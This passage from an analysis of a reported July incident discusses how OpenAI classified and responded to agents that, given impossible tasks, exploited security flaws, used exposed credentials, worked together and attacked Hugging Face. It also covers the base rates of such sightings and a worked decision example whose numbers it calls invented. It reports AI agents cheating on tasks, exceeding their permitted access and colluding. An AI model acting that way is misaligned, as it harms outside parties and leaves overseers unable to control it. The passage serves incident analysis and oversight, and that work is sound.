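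The scope of the rules was the next biggest problem, and the amount of evidence required was the smallest. The EU's reporting duty applies only after particular harms occur and may not cover prototypes, while the FRONTIER Act provides for reports but not inspections.

OpenAI also classified the problem too narrowly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. On 5 July, responders repaired the flaw that the agents had used. That would have been a good response to an ordinary security breach, but these agents still had impossible tasks and therefore reason to look for another flaw, which they found within days.

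### How many similar sightings came to nothing

The staff who noticed the May behaviour had to pick it out from a great deal of other odd behaviour, so it was a less obvious warning then than it seems now, after what happened in July. OpenAI reports that most cases of models cheating on tasks are simple shortcuts, such as looking up the answer on a public website.

Unlike the May team, OpenAI's investigators could also search millions of past runs with monitoring tools they had improved using lessons from the incident. They found other activity that might have looked ominous at the time. On 26 May, for example, agents in an unrelated run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

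Some evidence suggests that serious cases are not extremely rare. Anthropic's models broke into three companies, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But these are cases that somebody considered worth recording. To calculate a base rate, developers would also have to count the sightings that turned out not to be serious. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, which would help developers calculate that rate.

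The base rate strongly affects what OpenAI should have done. Suppose that halting one evaluation for a week does 1 unit of harm, and letting a dangerous one continue does 50. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 2%. Suppose also that signs of agents controlling an internal service, like those found on 5 July, are 30 times as common in dangerous cases as in harmless ones.

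| Share of sightings that lead to an outside attack | Chance of danger in late May | Chance of danger on 5 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 1.5% |

At the higher base rate, OpenAI should have let its work continue in May but kept the tests off in July. At the lower one, restarting the tests on 7 July was defensible on the evidence. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's staff had no good way to choose between the two base rates.

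The company could still have looked for more evidence before restarting the tests. It had already stopped them, and waiting a few more days would have done little harm. Asking other teams whether they had seen anything similar would probably have uncovered the May sighting, and reading the agents' messages would have shown that the agents were working together.
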